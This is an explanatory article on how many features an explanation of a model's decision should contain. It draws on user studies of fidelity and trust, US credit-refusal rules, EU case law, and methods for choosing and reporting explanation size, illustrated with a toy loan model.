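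*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers this case. An explanation encodes the answer if knowing that the selector chose those features gives information about the answer beyond what their values give. In the last row of the table, a refusal is 69% likely given the value alone, but certain given that the selector also chose that feature.

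Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X and ROAR can both score an explanation that encodes the answer above one that does not. Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for the extra information in the choice of features. They used it on explanations from a language model that judged whether texts were positive or negative, and found that the explanations encoded the answer even though the prompt asked the model to avoid this.

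An exact sufficient subset cannot encode the answer in this sense, because its values already determine the prediction. The choice of subset can still reveal the values of features outside it. If a program always returns a smallest sufficient subset and gives "income, stable job, savings" for an approval, the applicant must have neither low debt nor a long credit history, since either would have allowed a smaller subset.

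In *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, Lyu (2025) says that a selector's explanation can be unfaithful because it leaks information about the label or about unselected features. Her remedy, sequential unmasking without reversion, reveals features in steps. At each step, the selector chooses what to reveal next using only the values already revealed, and it cannot hide a feature again.

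Suppose such a selector starts with income for everyone, moves on to low debt if the answer is "yes", and stops when the decision is certain. Applicant 1's explanation is then income and low debt. For Applicant 2, low debt is "no", so the selector checks credit history and then stops. This explanation has three features, one more than the minimal set of income and credit history, because it includes low debt, which the selector had to check first.

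## How many features an explanation should have

The smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction may contain two features for one applicant and four for another, and a list of feature attributions can stop after any number of them. Adding features usually improves fidelity, so the argument for using fewer depends on what readers can do with an explanation and, in lending, also on the law.

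### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded price for every typical apartment, so only the presentation of the model differed.

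The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and those who had a model began by guessing what it would predict for each apartment. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worse than even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, gave the same results.

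Eight weights are therefore harder to use than two, but this doesn't show that an explanation of the eight-feature model should drop six features. The two-feature model used only two features, so a short explanation of it left nothing out. A two-feature explanation of the eight-feature model would have been less faithful, and the experiments did not test whether it would still have helped.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 335 people to predict the decisions of classifiers with five features. One group saw attributions, shown as a bar for each feature indicating how strongly it counted for or against the decision. This group generally predicted better than people who saw no explanation. In a preliminary study, 20 students thought aloud as they worked. When shown these bars, they all roughly added them up, concentrating on the longest and turning to the shorter ones when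 the total was close to zero.

A reader who adds up the visible bars treats every omitted feature as contributing zero. Cutting the short bars therefore does the most harm when the prediction is close, because readers would have used them. One remedy is to show the total contribution of the omitted features as a single bar, as SHAP's waterfall plot does.

Showing whether each feature counts for or against the decision also helps. Another group saw bars only for features that supported the decision. In 22% to 35% of these sessions, depending on the dataset, the participant's answers best matched a strategy that ignored the explanation.

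Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied the number of features from one to nine, but with simulated readers. With more features, these readers became more accurate if they saw signed bars and less accurate if they saw no explanation. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on people.

Other studies found no effect of explanation size. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), language models' answers to questions about a text were no easier to predict when explanations named the top three features instead of only the top one. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affects how well people can tell which model is more accurate.

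### Trusting a model and catching its mistakes

Being able to predict a model did not lead people to use it better. In the apartment experiments, participants would have made better estimates by copying the model's price. Those shown the two-feature model with its weights followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. In the first experiment, the two-feature group reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, also found no significant difference in how far participants moved their own estimates towards the model's.

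Seeing the weights could even make a bad prediction harder to notice. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared.

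Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The weights made no significant difference to those who saw the warning, which supports this suspicion. This experiment used only the two-feature model, so even a short explanation can distract.

An explanation can also affect people's trust differently from their understanding. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave usable answers. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing the answers of a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants also saw four highlighted words that had mattered to the classifier, and others saw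 four words chosen at random. The table gives the average trust participants reported in a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected people's trust more than the explanation did, and no explanation increased trust. Explanations made of random words clearly reduced trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, but people reported the same trust in the one with 97% accuracy whether the words were faithful or random.

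Participants' behaviour differed from what they reported. When the 97% classifier made a mistake on a tweet that a participant had labelled correctly, the participant switched to the wrong label 36% of the time with faithful words, 17% with random words and 6% with no words. These figures are rough because the classifier made so few mistakes that each participant had only about one chance to make this error. But they suggest that a faithful explanation can lead people to accept a wrong prediction, even if they report less trust in the system.

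### How much fidelity readers need

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied fidelity directly. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and the explanation highlighted a stretch. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the stretch that determined the class. For the others, it was shifted sideways, so it missed part of that stretch and covered an irrelevant part of the curve instead. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

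| Overlap with the right stretch | Average correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the benefit was gone at 70% overlap. The results don't establish whether readers can tolerate a smaller loss of fidelity. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. The shifted highlights also added false information, whereas a shortened list only leaves information out. The percentages therefore can't serve as a threshold for choosing k.

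Participants also rated the explanations, and their ratings correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the overlap was complete. With a less faithful explanation, someone may feel they understand the model when they don't. We therefore can't rely on readers to notice low fidelity, and whoever produces the explanation has to measure it.

### The limits of four and seven items

People often justify short explanations by citing the limits of working memory. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit closer to four. An item can be a familiar group. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as the names of three US agencies. Neither number directly limits how many features an explanation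 can name, because an explanation on a page stays visible while people use it.

Lage and colleagues tested the effect of an explanation's length by giving people sets of rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, mainly those who had passed the practice questions. The rule sets in the length experiments had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to response time, while each newly defined concept added about six. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

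Ten lines therefore took longer to use but were not clearly too many. This may not hold for less careful readers, because the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions and told the rest to put accuracy before speed. The rules were also complete, so these experiments, like the apartment ones, did not test the effect of leaving something out of an explanation.

The greater burden of new concepts suggests that using familiar features matters as much as using few. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested the effect of understandable features on the public phone-customer and smoking datasets described earlier. Sixty people compared explanations from two models that each used five features. One model's features were chosen only for prediction, and the other's were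 chosen partly for understandability. People preferred the more understandable version in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data. When 59 other people rated the explanations one at a time, the difference was not significant. Because every explanation used five features, the study doesn't show whether five is a good number.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, advises US lenders to give no more than four reasons for refusing credit, but requires them to disclose every principal reason. A lender with five principal reasons for a refusal would have to disclose all five.

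Some refusals have one decisive reason. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy, even if that feature rarely affects other applicants. When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgment, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. If the decision depended on both parts, the lender must give reasons from each, and the advice about four reasons applies to the combined total.

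A lender that uses a scoring system can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The choice of average can change every reason on the list. Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant who has income but none of the other four features, and so scores 4. Among this lender's applicants, 80% have income, 50% have low debt, 50% have a long credit history, 90% have a stable job and 90% have savings, all independently. The applicant scored zero on each missing feature, so their shortfall on each one equals the average points in the table.

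| Missing feature | Average points, all applicants | Average points, applicants who scored exactly 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Long credit history | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Stable job | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Savings | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they will be debt and credit history when the applicant is compared with all applicants. They will be employment and savings when the comparison is with those who only just passed, because 78% of people who score exactly 6 do so through income, a stable job and savings. Debt and credit history are more useful to this applicant, since improving either one would secure the loan, while the other route requires both a stable job and savings. Listing all four reasons avoids the choice here, but listing every reason wouldn't work with 2,500 features.

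The two averages correspond to two fill-in rules. If a score is a simple sum of points and the fill-in rule draws at random from all applicants, the number of points by which an applicant falls below the overall average on a feature is that feature's Shapley value with the sign reversed. Comparing the applicant with people who only just passed is equivalent to drawing from those people instead.

When a lender uses a credit score to refuse someone credit, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the lender's duty under Regulation B to explain the refusal.

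The CFPB's commentary contained all these provisions in August 2026. The agency has also issued guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, it warned that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. Circulars are easier to withdraw than regulations, and the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B.

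### Intelligible explanations in EU law

EU law sets no equivalent figure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in this position are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

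The Court held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. For the applicant who scored 4, such an explanation might be "with low debt, you would have been approved". This explanation is true of the model and names only one feature, but it leaves out that income counted in the applicant's favour and that a long credit history would also have led to approval.

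A list of Shapley values may not be intelligible enough. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, one expert called a SHAP plot for an individual decision "somewhat useful", another called it "uninformative", and two thought such explanations might mislead. The plots might still help someone contest a decision, since they show where to inquire further.

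### Choosing k from a curve

A developer can measure the error at each value of k and look for the smallest k with an acceptable error, since neither the experiments nor the law gives a value that works everywhere.

The table does this for the original loan model, in which half of all applicants have any given feature. For each applicant and explanation size, the chosen features are the ones that best preserve the decision when the others vary at random.

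| k | Average sufficiency error | Largest error for any applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Two features seem to be enough on average, but not for every applicant. The error at every size up to three features is largest for the applicant who has no income but is approved on the other four features. Someone who knows only two of those features would be wrong about the approval more than a third of the time. A real lender should calculate the error for each group of applicants as well as the average, because fidelity can differ between groups by 20 percentage points or more.

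Letting k vary between inputs can keep most explanations short. For the loan model, two features guarantee the decision for 27 of the 32 possible applicants, four applicants need three, and one needs four. The average is 2.2 features, whereas a fixed k would have to be four to give everyone the same guarantee. A fixed k makes explanations easier to compare and print on a form, but most applicants would read two features they didn't need.

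The number needed can vary just as much on real data. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) counted how many of LIME's top-ranked features it took to change a heart-disease model's predictions. The average was 4.2 of 13 features, but the standard deviation was 5.2, so a four-feature explanation would have been too long for some patients and far too short for others.

A curve also needs a comparison with randomly chosen features. Papenmeier and colleagues cut tweets down to the highlighted words and checked how often their 97% classifier gave the same answer as for the full tweet:

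| Words kept | Chosen by the explanation method | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 98% | 74% |

Going from one word to four improved the explanation by only one point, so one word is enough if the aim is to reproduce the classifier's answer. Four random words did much better than one random word because they made up over a quarter of an average tweet, so a score of 74% would be poor for a four-word explanation, although it might look respectable by itself. The test doesn't show that the classifier didn't use the other words, since several words in a tweet might each have been enough to produce the same answer.

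The developer should choose k on one sample of cases and measure the error on another. Otherwise the developer will tend to pick sets of features that did well by luck. Suppose 20 candidate sets would each preserve a prediction 90% of the time, and the developer tests each with 100 random draws. The best of them will typically score about 95%. Testing that set again with new draws removes the effect of picking the highest score. The second sample also needs enough cases from each group. With 50 cases, a measured error of 10% has a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

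A reasonable stopping rule is to take the smallest k that keeps both the average error and the error for the worst-off group below limits chosen in advance. In the loan example, treating each possible applicant as a group, limits of 5% on average and 30% for the worst-off give k = 3. The average limit alone would give k = 2. Stopping at the curve's elbow, where extra features start to help less, may leave the error too high. People often stop there anyway, and F-Fidelity looks for a similar turning point.

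The right limits depend on how much a wrong impression could harm the reader. If no explanation of a manageable length meets them, the developer can offer a longer one on request or use a simpler model. Raising the limits until a short explanation meets them would defeat their purpose.

### What to report with a short explanation

Since readers can't see what an explanation leaves out, its producer should record how well it matches the model. Take "income" as the explanation of Applicant 1's approval:

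| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sufficiency error: how often the decision changes when income stays fixed and the other features vary |
| Fill-in rule | The other four features drawn at random from all applicants |
| Remaining error | 19% for this applicant, 21% on average over all applicants |
| Known stand-ins | None in the general population; low debt in the town where the two always coincide |

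The record has to include the fidelity measure and the fill-in rule because changing either can change the score of the same explanation. When the error is estimated from a sample, the record should also give the margin of error and the error for the worst-off group.

Applicants need to know whether the list of features is complete, but they don't need this table. One accurate sentence is enough, such as "Your income was the main reason, but other features could have changed the decision." Auditors need the full record, including how the producer chose k and whether other sets of features would have explained the decision equally well.

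Stand-ins are the hardest item to report. To find them, the developer can look for features that predict a named feature well, then change each one separately and see whether the model's output changes. If the two features never differ in the data, the test depends on invented inputs, and the developer should state this in the report.
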